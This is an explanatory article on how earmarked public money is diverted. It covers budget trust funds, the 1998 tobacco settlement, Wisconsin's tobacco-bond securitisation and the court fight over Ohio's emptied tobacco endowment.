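# How earmarked public money is diverted, and which legal protections have held

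## What earmarking promises and how the promise is undone

Earmarking means reserving a particular revenue for a particular purpose, by law or by formal promise. The British call it hypothecation. A government may tie a fuel tax to road repairs or a payroll tax to pensions. It can also earmark money from a lawsuit, such as the payments that American states won from tobacco companies in 1998. The usual alternative is general funding, in which taxes go into one pool that the legislature divides.

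Earmarked money is a large part of public finance. According to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), 35 percent of US federal receipts in 2025, or about $1.8 trillion, went into trust funds, which are accounts the law dedicates to stated purposes.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, distinguishes strong earmarking, where the revenue determines the spending or at least has to match it, from weak earmarking, where the link is purely formal. Under a weak earmark for hospitals, for example, the legislature decides how much to spend on them in the ordinary way and then labels part of that sum as revenue from a particular tax.

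Diversion is any use of earmarked money that defeats its stated purpose. It includes theft and illegal spending, but much diversion is lawful, because the legislature that reserved the money usually keeps the power to lift the restriction.

### From a tax to a payment

Earmarked tax goes through several steps before it is spent. In the US federal system, the Treasury first credits tax revenue to an account. Money that no law reserves, including virtually all income tax, goes to the general fund. Reserved money goes to a trust fund or a "special fund", which differs only in name.

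Earmarked money cannot be spent without an appropriation, which is legal authority from the legislature to spend public money. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The president's budget office releases the authority to the agency, often quarter by quarter. The agency then signs a contract or awards a grant, which creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The budget records an outlay, which is what most people mean by spending, only when the agency pays. Earmarked money can therefore sit in the correct account for years without being paid to anyone.

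Much depends on how long the appropriation lasts. Congress makes some appropriations for one year, some for several years and some permanently. Most federal trust funds have a permanent appropriation, so the money keeps flowing unless Congress passes a law to stop it. With an annual appropriation, the programme's supporters have to win a vote every year, and they can lose the money if Congress passes nothing.

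Britain pays its taxes into a Consolidated Fund and keeps a separate National Insurance Fund for contributory benefits such as the state pension. *Hypothecation, health taxation and hysterisis* (Tax Journal, 2018) explains that the government may not transfer the insurance fund's surplus to the Consolidated Fund but borrows it instead, and that general taxation covers the insurance fund's deficits. The article describes the earmark as "weak and nominal".

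The U.S. government also borrows from its earmarked funds, and critics often call that diversion. *Federal Trust and Other Earmarked Funds* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that the Treasury mixes the cash with its other money and uses it to pay current bills, but in most cases gives the fund interest-bearing securities that it can redeem later. Medicare's hospital fund redeemed some of its securities between 1992 and 1998, when its costs exceeded its tax revenue. Such borrowing therefore does not by itself defeat the purpose of earmarking, but it makes the fund's savings a claim on the Treasury, which must raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow when the claim falls due.

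### Budget trust funds and legal trusts

Calling earmarked public money a "trust fund" overstates how well it is protected. In a legal trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries who can enforce the terms in court. Neither the trustees nor the beneficiaries can rewrite those terms.

A budget trust fund is a government account with the word "trust" in its name. According to the White House, the government owns the assets of most federal trust funds and can unilaterally change what goes in, what comes out and what the money is for. The GAO says the government owes the beneficiaries no fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care that binds a private trustee. Lawmakers at least try to use this power to alter the funds. Members of Congress introduced more than 580 bills to create or modify federal trust funds in the eighteen months to July 2010, according to the Congressional Research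 Service's *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* (2010).

The "trust fund" label is close to arbitrary. One life insurance fund for veterans is a trust fund and another is not, though both collect dedicated money from veterans and pay their beneficiaries. Even if a programme has trust fund status and must by law pay everyone who qualifies, Congress and the president can still change the underlying law, as the GAO noted in *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds*.

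Governments sometimes act as real trustees. The United States holds money for Indian tribes in a fiduciary capacity, and the federal budget excludes that money because the tribes own it. Asking who owns the assets and who could sue is a fair rough test for any fund that is called a trust.

The GAO thought the misleading name might still give budget trust funds "some degree of political protection", since voters who confuse the two meanings of "trust fund" expect the government to behave like a trustee.

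### What one legislature can promise the next

A legislature can ordinarily repeal anything an earlier one enacted. In Britain this is a basic constitutional principle, and UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* states that "no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change". American judges trace their version at least as far back as *Fletcher v. Peck*, an 1810 Supreme Court case. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, cites the case for the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

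In 2002, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors, arguing that legislatures should be free to do so and that the US Constitution permits it. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks the dispute has little practical importance in Congress. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a later Congress can pass a valid law even if it ignores an earlier "do not repeal" clause.

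A legislature can still put obstacles in the way of later changes, which Doran calls soft entrenchment. His main example is a 2011 budget law that capped much federal spending for ten years, with automatic cuts if a later Congress exceeded the caps. Later Congresses loosened the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. An earmark in an ordinary statute is about as strong as those caps. Somebody has to propose the change and win a vote for it in public, which may not be much of an obstacle when money is short.

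Doran excludes contracts and property from his definition of the problem, and *Fletcher v. Peck* shows why. Georgia's legislature had sold a large tract of land, a later legislature tried to annul the sale, and the Supreme Court held the state to its grant. Signing a contract or handing money to independent trustees may therefore bind a government where a statute would not.

An earmark can also be written into a constitution, which ranks above ordinary law. If a state constitution reserves a tax for schools, the legislature can reassign the tax only through a constitutional amendment, which voters must approve in nearly every American state. But the clause protects only what its wording covers, so the legislature may still be free to cut all other school funding. Britain has no such higher law. Parliament created a Health and Social Care Levy in 2021, with the purpose written into the act,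 and repealed it the next year.

### Eight routes of diversion

The examples below are invented. They all concern a state that taxes fireworks to pay for hospital burn units.

| Route | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rule at the start | Promises a use for the money without enacting it | The governor pledges the tax to burn units, but the act sends it to the general budget. |
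| Sweep | Passes a law that moves an earmarked fund's unspent balance into the general budget or another fund | The burn fund has $30 million left in June, and the legislature takes it to close a deficit. |
| Supplanting | Cuts ordinary spending on the purpose because earmarked money now pays for it | The tax brings the units $10 million, and their regular grant falls by $8 million. |
| Widening the permitted purpose | Rewrites the list of allowed uses | "Burn units" becomes "public safety", and the fund buys police cars. |
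| Offset or rescission | Cancels spending authority already granted but not yet used (rescission), or counts a cut in one programme as payment for another (offset) | A law cancels $12 million that the units had yet to commit and counts the saving towards a new stadium. |
| Leaving money unspent under an annual cap | Collects the revenue but limits each year's spending from it | The tax raises $10 million a year, and the budget lets the units spend $6 million. |
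| Borrowing against future receipts | Sells bonds backed by future payments to get the money now (securitisation) | The state sells twenty years of fireworks tax to investors and spends the proceeds in one year. |
| Taking control of the board | Replaces the people who decide on grants | The governor gains the power to dismiss the fund's trustees, and their successors pay for a road. |

Milder versions of several of these are routine in Washington. Congress set up a Violent Crime Reduction Trust Fund in 1994 but gave it no dedicated revenue, so budget officials declined to classify it as a trust fund. The law set aside 30 percent of customs duties to expand the market for certain farm products, but the GAO found that most of that money was supporting child nutrition. Under the rescission procedure, the president may send Congress a list of proposed cancellations and withhold the money for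 up to 45 days while Congress decides. The White House reports that Congress agreed to cancel $9.4 billion this way in 2025.

Some diversions are easier for an outsider to spot than others. A sweep or a rescission leaves behind a law that states the amount. An annual cap on spending is harder to recognize as a diversion because the unspent money stays in the earmarked fund. Meanwhile, the Treasury borrows that money, which reduces how much it needs to borrow from the public, and the growing balance becomes a target for a sweep. Control of the board matters most for an endowment, which keeps and invests its capital and spends only the earnings or a fixed share, because whoever controls the board controls all of the fund's money rather than only one year's income.

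Supplanting doesn't show up in the fund's own books. An auditor who follows the fireworks tax will find that every dollar reaches a burn unit. The government makes the cut in another part of the budget, where it can blame a bad year.

### Additionality

To detect supplanting one has to look at total spending on the purpose. Additionality is the share of earmarked money that raises this total above what it would otherwise have been:

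additionality rate = (S1 − S0) / E

S1 is total spending on the purpose with the earmark, S0 is what total spending would have been without it, and E is the earmarked revenue.

Suppose a programme receives 100 from the general budget. An earmark adds 40, and the legislature then cuts the general budget's share to 75, so the total is 115. If the programme would have stayed at 100 without the earmark, the rate is (115 − 100) / 40, or 37.5 percent. The rate would have been 100 percent if the legislature had left the 100 alone, and zero if it had cut 40. A cut of more than 40 would have left the programme with less than it had before the earmark.

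The weak point is S0, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the earmark. The same accounts can therefore produce different rates, depending on the S0 assumed. The example assumed it was 100. A finance minister might reply that revenues were falling and the programme would have dropped to 90 anyway, which makes the rate 25/40, or 62.5 percent. The programme's advocates might answer that demand was rising and it would have grown to 110, which makes the rate 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

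An error in S0 distorts the additionality rate more when the earmark is small relative to the programme. If the earmark is 40 and the programme is 1,000, a 1 percent error in S0 is an error of 10, which moves the rate by 25 percentage points. A precise rate for a small levy on top of a large budget therefore deserves suspicion, whichever side produces it.

Governments rarely make the calculation easy. *The hypothecated taxes debate is back*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), pointed out that ministers had not made clear which extra costs the British levy of 2021 would meet or what would happen to the funding from general taxation. Without a stated baseline, a later government can defend almost any total as additional. The UK National Lottery, which came with a promise of additional spending, raises the same difficulty.

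### The case for earmarking and the case against

The main argument for earmarking is consent. The Office of Health Economics, a British research body, suggested in *Hypothecated Health Taxes* (1995) that people who distrust governments may accept a tax rise for health that they would refuse for anything else, because the earmark gives them some safeguard. The other common argument is stability. UK health spending has varied sharply from year to year, while a nurse takes three years to train and a consultant about twelve, so the Office of Health Economics (2018) saw more stable funding as a reason to earmark. This argument is weaker, because under what RAND's *Tax Funding of Health and Social Care Internationally* (2018) describes as "hard" hypothecation, a health service could spend only what its tax raised, and a recession that reduced the tax's revenue would shrink the service too. A top-up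 from general taxation would prevent that but weaken the earmark.

The case against earmarking is that needs change, and elected governments should be able to move money to where it is needed more. This has long been the British Treasury's view. *Hypothecated funding for health and care* (2018), from the health policy charity The King's Fund, lists lost flexibility first among the Treasury's reasons. Patricia Hewitt, then a Treasury minister, told the Commons that governments generally set spending "according to need rather than the source of the revenue" (Hansard, 1998). A legislature that takes money from an idle fund to pay for flood relief breaks a promise but may still be doing the right thing. Earmarks can also waste money, because the groups that benefit will press the government to spend all the revenue from the tax, whether or not the spending is needed.

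The two cases conflict more directly than their advocates tend to admit. An earmark that the legislature can offset in full leaves lawmakers' flexibility intact but adds no money for the purpose. To add money, an earmark must limit their choices. In 1998 Congress guaranteed many highway and transit programmes a level of spending based on fuel tax receipts, but kept them under the overall cap on annual appropriations. The GAO observed that this left lawmakers less room to trade one programme off against another under the cap.

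## The 1998 tobacco settlement: payments with no spending rule

In the mid-1990s American states began suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. The other four states had already settled separately. Under the Master Settlement Agreement the companies pay the states every year in perpetuity and accept limits on their marketing, such as a ban on cartoon characters in advertisements. *Tobacco Settlement* (Shames 2007), GAO testimony to the US Senate, called the agreement the largest civil settlement in US history and estimated the first 25 years of payments at $200 billion.

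The agreement does not restrict how the states spend these payments, so a state can use them to build a road or cut a tax without breaching it.

### How the payments work

Each state receives a fixed percentage of the annual total, which the negotiators based partly on its smoking-related health costs. California and New York get nearly 13 percent each, and Wyoming gets about a quarter of 1 percent. The total starts from a scheduled sum, which was $4.5 billion in 2000, $8 billion in 2004 and $9 billion a year from 2018. An independent auditor then makes two large adjustments. The first raises the scheduled sum by 3 percent a year or the rate of inflation, whichever is greater, and the increases compound. The second adjusts it for how many cigarettes the original companies ship compared with 1997.

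Wynn and Drilias (2019), in *Tobacco Settlement and Securitization and Repurchase Transactions*, a paper from the Wisconsin legislature's budget office, give the figures needed to follow one year through. By 2018 the inflation adjustment had reached 79 percent. The companies had shipped 476 billion cigarettes in 1997 and shipped 210 billion in 2017, or 44.1 percent as many. So the scheduled $9 billion became roughly

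$9 billion × 1.79 × 0.441 = $7.1 billion

before further deductions. One of those deductions has caused years of litigation: the companies may pay less if the agreement costs them market share and a state has not properly enforced a law that makes outside firms bear similar costs. Wisconsin alone had $161 million in dispute by 2017.

In 2007 some analysts expected the inflation adjustment to outweigh the fall in smoking. In Wisconsin the two effects roughly cancelled out. The state received $130 million in 2004 and $125 million in 2018, when a dollar bought considerably less. The formula also gives the states a collective financial interest in cigarette sales, although a state that persuades its own residents to quit loses only its share of the resulting drop in national payments.

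The negotiators earmarked $1.7 billion in scheduled payments, most of it due by 2003, for a new national foundation to reduce youth smoking and educate the public. They could have attached similar terms to the states' payments but did not.

Voter initiatives then restricted the use of the settlement money in six states, and legislatures passed restrictions in 30, according to Shames. Ohio's legislature later repealed its restriction and emptied the state's tobacco endowment, while Oklahoma's endowment, which voters had put in the state constitution, survived.

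### Where the money went, 2000 to 2005

Congress required the GAO to report each year on what the states did with the payments. The GAO surveyed the budget offices of all 46 states, asked them to sort their allocations into 13 categories, and checked the answers against budget documents and payment records where it could. All 46 replied to the final survey, according to GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2006), so the results have no sampling error, but they do depend on how the states classified their own money. The surveys also omit payments that went straight to cities and counties in New York and California. In California, those payments equalled the state's own share.

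From fiscal year 2000 to 2005 the states took in $52.6 billion. The tobacco companies paid $36.5 billion of it, and the other $16 billion came from investors who bought bonds from 15 states. Fourteen of those states raised about $15.4 billion from bonds backed by tobacco payments. Oregon raised $658 million from bonds that were not backed by tobacco payments.

| Category | Allocated ($ billion) | Share (%) | What the GAO counted |
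|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16.8 | 30.0 | Health insurance, hospitals, public health, research |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9 | Balancing budgets and closing deficits |
| Unallocated | 6.6 | 11.9 | Money with no decided use |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1 | General funds, law enforcement, legal fees |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0 | Building projects, including hospitals and schools |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5 | Preschool to university |
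| Debt service | 3.0 | 5.4 | Repaying the tobacco bonds |
| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5 | Prevention, help with quitting, enforcement |
| Tobacco regions | 1.5 | 2.7 | Economic development |
| Other | 2.9 | 5.2 | Social services, reserves, tax cuts, payments to growers |

The allocations total $56 billion, more than the states received, because states earned interest and carried money over from year to year. Some dollars may therefore be counted twice, first as unallocated and later under their eventual use.

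According to the GAO, budget shortfalls and general purposes together took 30 percent of the settlement money, almost exactly as much as health. Adding reserves, tax cuts, debt service and all unallocated money raises that share to just under half. These figures do not support critics' frequent claim that most of the money went into general budgets.

The 22.9 percent for shortfalls is probably too low because the GAO did not collect data on that category for 2000 and 2001. In the other four years, shortfalls and general purposes accounted for about 37 percent of allocations, which is still well short of "most" but more than the 28 percent that went to health.

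The bigger problem is that the categories don't measure additionality, or how much the money increased spending. Much of the health money went to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. States were already paying for Medicaid, so they could easily use the new money to replace their own. Wisconsin did this a few years after the surveys ended, when it moved $309 million of tobacco bond money into Medicaid in 2008–09 and the legislature cut the general revenue budgeted for Medicaid by the same amount across two years. A survey like the GAO's would have counted the whole sum as health spending, although none of it was additional to the budget before the cut.

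The GAO's figures may also understate health spending. Massachusetts put all of its fiscal 2005 payments into its general fund, and state general funds help pay for Medicaid, so the label "general purposes" doesn't show how much health care the money paid for. The GAO also counted money as allocated once a state had set it aside, whether or not anyone had spent it.

The tobacco control figure is small but easier to interpret, because there was little earlier spending for the settlement money to replace. Only Arizona, California and Massachusetts spent anything on tobacco prevention before 1999, according to *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending FY1999*, a series compiled by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. By fiscal 2002 the states were spending $750 million a year. The GAO's survey for that year shows that $375 million of settlement money went to tobacco control, which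 suggests that the settlement paid for about half. Much of that $375 million was probably new spending.

### The recession years

The six-year totals don't show how much states' use of the money changed during the period. The US economy went into recession in 2001, and states' tax revenues fell. Over the next three years, states used more and more of the tobacco money to balance their budgets.

| Fiscal year | Raised from bonds ($ billion) | Allocated to budget shortfalls ($ billion) | Shortfalls' share of allocations (%) |
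|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 2003 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 36 |
| 2004 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 44 |
| 2005 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 |

Two states account for most of the rise and fall in tobacco money used to cover budget shortfalls. In 2004, New York allocated $3.8 billion to shortfalls and New Jersey $873 million, together about 92 percent of the national total. The other 44 states used only about 8 percent of that year's tobacco money for shortfalls.

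The annual payments were too small to close a large deficit, but states could raise much more by selling bonds backed by future payments. New York's payment in 2004 was $349 million, while its bond sales that year raised $4.2 billion. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2005) noted that states had often earmarked bond proceeds for budget shortfalls. Most of the spending on shortfalls ended when the bond sales stopped. The drop to 4 percent in 2005 is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since the largest states had already sold years of future payments.

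States cut spending on tobacco prevention in two downturns. It fell by 28 percent between fiscal 2002 and 2005, recovered by 2008, and fell by 36 percent in the four years after the financial crisis. These figures come from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and cover all state money spent on prevention, including tobacco taxes. Such cuts would be expected when a programme has to compete for money every year and no rule protects its funding.

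### How Wisconsin sold its payments

Wisconsin securitised its tobacco payments in 2002, and Wynn and Drilias set out the arithmetic.

Wisconsin's Department of Administration set up a nonprofit company, the Badger Tobacco Asset Securitization Corporation, to buy the state's settlement payments, and the department's secretary appointed its three directors. The state assigned the company the next 30 years of payments, worth an estimated $5.4 billion. The company sold investors $1.567 billion of bonds, at an interest cost of about 6.5 percent, and pledged the tobacco payments to repay them. After setting aside $292 million for reserves, interest and fees, it gave Wisconsin the remaining $1.275 billion.

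The state had planned to save part of this. A 2001 law would have sent $450 million to the general fund and the remainder, then estimated at $570 million, to a permanent endowment. Each year 8.5 percent of the endowment's value would have gone to the general fund, so the endowment would have shrunk unless its investments earned about that much. Even this plan was partly a way to deal with a deficit. In its 2001–03 budget proposal, the Wisconsin Department of Administration had wanted to use $350 million of the proceeds on the state's structural deficit.

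The endowment didn't last long enough for the 8.5 percent rule to be tested. In 2002 the legislature changed the law so that the state would spend all the proceeds within the two-year budget. The state put $681 million into the general fund. The other $594 million passed through the endowment and went to counties and municipalities in November 2002, replacing grants the state would otherwise have paid from general revenue.

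In exchange, Wisconsin expected to receive no tobacco money from mid-2003 until about 2017. It would get 60.5 cents for each dollar of payments it gave up. Most of that loss is the ordinary price of getting money early, so the deal was not especially bad as a loan. Wynn and Drilias also compare present values, which discount later payments because money is worth more now than later. By that measure, the deal cost the state $41 million, or about 3 percent of the value of the payments it gave up.

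The deal did more to limit later legislatures' choices. If Wisconsin had kept its payments, a legislature elected in 2006 could have spent that year's money on prevention, whatever its predecessors had done. After the sale, the payments belonged to the company and were pledged to its bondholders, which gave investors a much stronger claim on the money than any health programme had ever had. A later legislature could not simply take the payments back, just as Georgia could not take back the land it had sold in *Fletcher v. Peck*.

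In fiscal 2005, California, Rhode Island and South Carolina, like Wisconsin, used all of their payments to service tobacco bonds, and New Jersey used nearly all of its payments. The share of the 46 states' allocations that went to debt service rose from 2 percent in 2002 to 24 percent in 2005.

In 2009 Wisconsin bought back its tobacco payments by issuing $1.53 billion of new bonds to retire the old ones, and it moved the expected repayment date from 2018 to 2029. The longer term freed $309 million at once, which replaced general revenue in Medicaid, and $50 million a year after that. In December 2018 the state still owed $1.529 billion. In the 2023–25 budget, more than twenty years after Wisconsin spent the original proceeds, lawmakers provided $400 million towards paying off the debt, which was costing taxpayers about $111 million a year, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Appropriation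 Obligation Bonds*.

Supporters of these sales argued that if people smoked less and the payments fell short, investors would bear the loss. Critics called the deals "payday loans". *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States with Billions in Toxic Debt*, ProPublica's analysis of more than 100 deals, published in The Bond Buyer, reports both views. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Riskiest Municipal Tobacco Bonds Hit by Smoking Declines* (2025), the riskiest tobacco bonds lost 4.1 percent in 2025 because smoking was falling faster than their designers had assumed, while comparable municipal debt gained 2.6 percent. Wisconsin, however, gave up its protection from such losses in 2009, when it promised to repay its new bonds from general revenue. In 2017–18 its tobacco income fell $2.1 million short of covering payments on those bonds and the Medicaid transfer.

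Some states borrowed on much worse terms. About $3 billion of the tobacco debt that ProPublica examined was in capital appreciation bonds, on which the borrower pays nothing for decades and then owes the principal and all the accumulated interest. The borrowers promised to repay $64 billion on these bonds, about 21 times what they received. ProPublica's *The Hidden Costs of Tobacco Debt* estimated that early repayment would reduce this to about five times, compared with three times for an ordinary bond.

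### Prevention spending in 2026

The most widely quoted figures on the settlement come from an annual report by six health organisations. The latest edition, *Broken Promises to Our Children* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026), puts state spending on tobacco prevention and help with quitting at $728.6 million in fiscal 2026. That is 22 percent of the $3.3 billion recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Only Maine meets that level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of it.

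The report also compares the $728.6 million with the $21.7 billion that the states will collect from tobacco this year, of which it is 3.4 percent. The $21.7 billion includes tobacco taxes, which the settlement did not create and which many legislatures enacted to raise general revenue, so the 3.4 percent is not the share of settlement money that states spend on prevention. It also does not continue the GAO's 3.5 percent for 2000 to 2005, which covered only settlement money and bond proceeds.

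The coalition campaigns for more prevention spending and higher tobacco taxes, so it has an interest in making the states look bad. Its spending totals are still useful, and the comparison with the CDC's recommendation is fairer than the 3.4 percent figure because it doesn't depend on how much tobacco revenue a state raises. The states spent $749.7 million on prevention in fiscal 2002, slightly more than they spend now, even before adjusting for 24 years of inflation.

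The share of adults who smoke still fell from 23.3 percent in 2000 to 10.8 percent in 2023, according to the American Lung Association (2026), which credits sustained prevention work. Some of the decline came from the settlement itself, because the companies raised cigarette prices to pay for it. Consumption fell by about 6.5 percent in 1999 alone, mostly because of the higher prices. The settlement therefore reduced smoking despite the low spending on prevention, though larger prevention programmes might have reduced it further.

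### Whose money was it?

The coalition says the states promised to use a significant part of the settlement to deal with the harm from tobacco. The states can reasonably reply that they had sued to recover money already spent on sick smokers, and the GAO describes the payments as reimbursement for past health costs. Taxpayers had covered those costs through general budgets, which left less for schools, roads and tax cuts. Some states told the GAO that they saw the payments as a chance to fund needs that health care costs had crowded out. On this view, a state that put its payments into the general fund was repaying the fund that had covered the costs.

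The argument is strong for the early payments but weaker for later ones. The states also gave up future claims for health costs from cigarettes the companies had not yet sold, so part of the money compensates them for the cost of treating future illnesses. A state that sells thirty years of payments and spends the proceeds in two leaves later taxpayers to cover those costs without the income meant to offset them.

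Wisconsin's lawsuit asked for reimbursement and for a court order making the companies fund public education about smoking and programmes to help people quit. Anti-smoking charities advanced money for the state's legal work, and Wisconsin later repaid them $230,000. The charities had reason to expect that prevention would get a substantial share of any settlement, but they had no contract or statute to enforce. State officials who later negotiated with opioid companies knew this history and wrote spending rules into the agreements.

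## Two tobacco endowments: Ohio's was emptied, Oklahoma's survived

In 2000, Ohio and Oklahoma each set up an endowment with part of their tobacco settlement money, mainly to reduce smoking. The settlement let states spend the payments on anything, so only state law could protect the endowments. Ohio's legislature created its endowment by ordinary statute, while Oklahoma's voters wrote theirs into the state constitution. In 2008, Ohio's legislature took most of the money in its endowment, and the courts allowed it. Oklahoma's legislature has tried several times to gain control of its fund or the payments into it, but every attempt up to 2026 has failed.

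| | Ohio | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Constitutional amendment |
| Who decided on grants | A foundation with 20 trustees | A board of seven directors |
| How to change the terms | An ordinary law | A majority in each chamber, then a statewide vote |
| Size | About $270 million in April 2008 | About $2.2 billion in April 2026 |
| Fate | The legislature liquidated it in 2008 | Still operating |

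### How Ohio built its endowment

Ohio expected $10.1 billion from the tobacco settlement by 2025. Its 2000 act divided the money among eight funds and put nearly $235 million towards preventing smoking and helping people quit. That $235 million went first into the state treasury, and the director of health then paid it into an endowment, which the state treasurer held in a custodial account outside the treasury. The act also created the Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Foundation and named it trustee of the endowment. The treasurer could pay money out only if the foundation's board authorized it.

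A reader of the act could easily have taken the endowment for a legal trust. The foundation had good reason to hope it was one, since the act barred the legislature from giving the foundation any general revenue. In an official guide, the Ohio Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Foundation (2002) expected the endowment to receive $1.2 billion over 12 years. By April 2008 the endowment held about $270 million. The foundation had spent some of its money on programmes, and the state had securitised its settlement payments.

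Two parts of the act suggested that later legislatures might redirect the money. One section acknowledged each legislature's right to set its own budget priorities, and another had a committee of lawmakers periodically review how the state used the settlement money.

### April 2008

The fullest account of what happened next is in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Tobacco Use Prevention & Control Foundation v. Boyce* (2009).

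On Wednesday 2 April, Governor Ted Strickland and legislative leaders of both parties announced a $1.57 billion jobs package. They planned to take about $230 million of it from the endowment. The foundation's executive director, Michael Renner, left a message for the assistant attorney general who normally advised the foundation, asking for legal advice before the board's regular meeting on Friday. He also asked for an outside lawyer, because the attorney general might have to represent both the foundation and the officials who wanted its money.

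On Thursday another assistant attorney general left Renner a message asking him to put his questions in writing. He wrote a letter but could not deliver it that day.

On Friday 4 April the board met without a lawyer from the attorney general's office. Nobody phoned to ask for one, and the members rejected a suggestion to hold a special meeting when a lawyer could attend. They voted unanimously to go into closed session "to consider confidential legal matters". For about two hours they discussed whether the endowment was a trust, whether to move money to an outside organisation, how much to move and who should get it. They also took a straw poll.

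When the board returned to public session, it discussed hiring a special lawyer for about ten minutes and approved the hire by 13 votes to 1. A member then moved to transfer $190 million to one or more of three anti-smoking and health organisations. The motion passed by 10 to 4 without public discussion.

The American Legacy Foundation, the national anti-smoking body created by the 1998 settlement, was the only one of the three organisations that was willing to sign and could act in time. On Tuesday 8 April Renner signed a contract in which Legacy promised to spend the $190 million on reducing smoking in Ohio. He testified that an assistant attorney general had reviewed and approved the contract. Renner then asked the treasurer to release the money.

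The legislature passed its own law the same day, ordering the treasurer to liquidate the endowment, keep $40 million for the foundation's existing obligations and put the rest into a new jobs fund.

The foundation sued the treasurer on 9 April, and a judge refused a temporary restraining order on 10 April. On 15 April the board voted to withdraw the transfer to Legacy. Legacy joined the lawsuit on 21 April, arguing that it already had a binding contract.

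On 6 May the legislature passed a second law, which abolished the foundation. It gave up to $40 million to a smaller prevention fund under the health department and the rest to the jobs fund. In later rulings, the Ohio Court of Appeals put the jobs fund's share at about $230 million, which fits an endowment of $270 million, but the state's highest court put it at about $190 million, the same sum as in the Legacy contract.

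### Who was left to sue

The May law transferred the foundation's pending lawsuits to the health department, which defended the legislature's decision, so the foundation lost control of its own case to protect the endowment. Legacy continued the litigation, joined by two former smokers, Robert Miller and David Weinmann. They had taken part in the foundation's quit-smoking programmes and claimed to be beneficiaries of a trust.

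The trial court froze the money and in August 2009 ruled for the two smokers. It found that the endowment met the requirements of a trust because it had a trustee, money, and beneficiaries, whom it identified as Ohio's young people and tobacco users. Under private trust law, someone who creates a trust can revoke it only if they reserved the power to do so, and the legislature had not. The judge also thought the state could have paid for the jobs package in other ways.

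The appeals court reversed this ruling in December 2009. A year later, the Ohio Supreme Court also ruled for the state, without a dissent, in *Tobacco Use Prevention & Control Found. Bd. of Trustees v. Boyce* (2010).

### Why the claims failed

The smokers mainly argued that the legislature had given up its power to take the money. They pointed out that it had moved the endowment out of the treasury and let the fund buy company shares, which Ohio's constitution forbids for state money.

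The Ohio Supreme Court concluded that neither the custodial account nor the permission to invest in shares showed that the legislature meant to create a trust. Ohio budgets for two years at a time, and an agency normally has to return unspent money at the end of that period. The court reasoned that a custodial account let the foundation keep the money for longer, and that the legislature had allowed investment in shares because it expected the foundation to spend the endowment slowly.

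More fundamentally, no Ohio legislature can bind the next one. A legislature can pass any law that the state or federal constitution does not forbid, and neither constitution protected the endowment. The court noted that Ohio had amended its constitution to reserve lottery revenue for education but had never amended it to protect tobacco money.

The appeal court had relied on a 2008 Colorado case. Colorado's legislature had moved more than $442 million out of 31 special funds, some of them called trusts, to balance its budget, and the state's highest court allowed the transfers. It reasoned that a legislature cannot create an irrevocable public trust, because that would mean giving away its constitutional powers by statute. On that reasoning, the rules for private trusts are irrelevant, because a private donor has no constitutional duty to keep control of the money.

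The smokers also compared the endowment with Ohio's public pension funds, which the legislature cannot take money from. But identifiable workers and their employers pay into those funds, and the workers have a legal right to the benefits. The tobacco money had belonged to the state from the start, and was meant to help the public in general.

After rejecting the trust argument, the court also rejected the claim that the 2008 law was retroactive. Ohio's constitution forbids laws that take away rights people already hold, but the smokers had no right to the money before the law took effect, and the law applied only from that day.

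The contract claims relied on clauses in the state and federal constitutions that bar states from impairing contracts. One claim treated the trust as a contract and failed because there was no trust. The other relied on the agreement with Legacy, which the board had discussed in private. Ohio's open meetings law requires public bodies to deliberate in public. One of its few exceptions covers talks with the body's own lawyer about a pending or imminent court case. That exception didn't apply because the board's lawyer was not in the room and the members had gone well beyond legal questions when they chose the sum and the recipients. The vote was therefore invalid, so Renner had no authority to sign and no contract existed.

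Legacy's side argued that the attorney general's office had sabotaged the board's attempts to comply by keeping its lawyer away. The court replied that the board could have held the discussion in public. In January, the Ohio Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2008-003* (2008) had already warned the trustees that even a separate nonprofit corporation might be subject to the open meetings law.

The courts never decided whether a properly approved contract would have saved the $190 million. *Fletcher v. Peck*, which held Georgia to its sale of land, gives some reason to think it would have. But the trial judge had found several other defects in the Legacy contract, and the board had cancelled its decision within two weeks. A board that acts only after the legislature announces its plans has little time to arrange such a transfer properly.

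### How Ohio might have protected the money

Two judges wrote separate opinions that suggest other ways in which Ohio could have secured the endowment.

Judge Sean Gallagher thought the legislature had arguably meant to create an irrevocable trust but had failed, because the statute named no person or organisation as beneficiary and gave nobody a property right in the money. He cited a recent Wisconsin ruling that treated named beneficiaries as the difference between a real trust and money set aside for a purpose. On his view, a better-drafted statute might have created an irrevocable trust.

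Judge William Harsha relied on a clause in Ohio's constitution that forbids any appropriation lasting more than two years. He argued that once the settlement payments had entered the treasury, the legislature could appropriate them for only two years at a time, and that moving them to a custodial account was an indirect way of doing what the constitution prohibited. In his view, the unspent money should have gone back to the treasury after two years, regardless of what the 2000 act said. Harsha thought the legislature could have avoided the limit by sending the payments straight to a custodial account.

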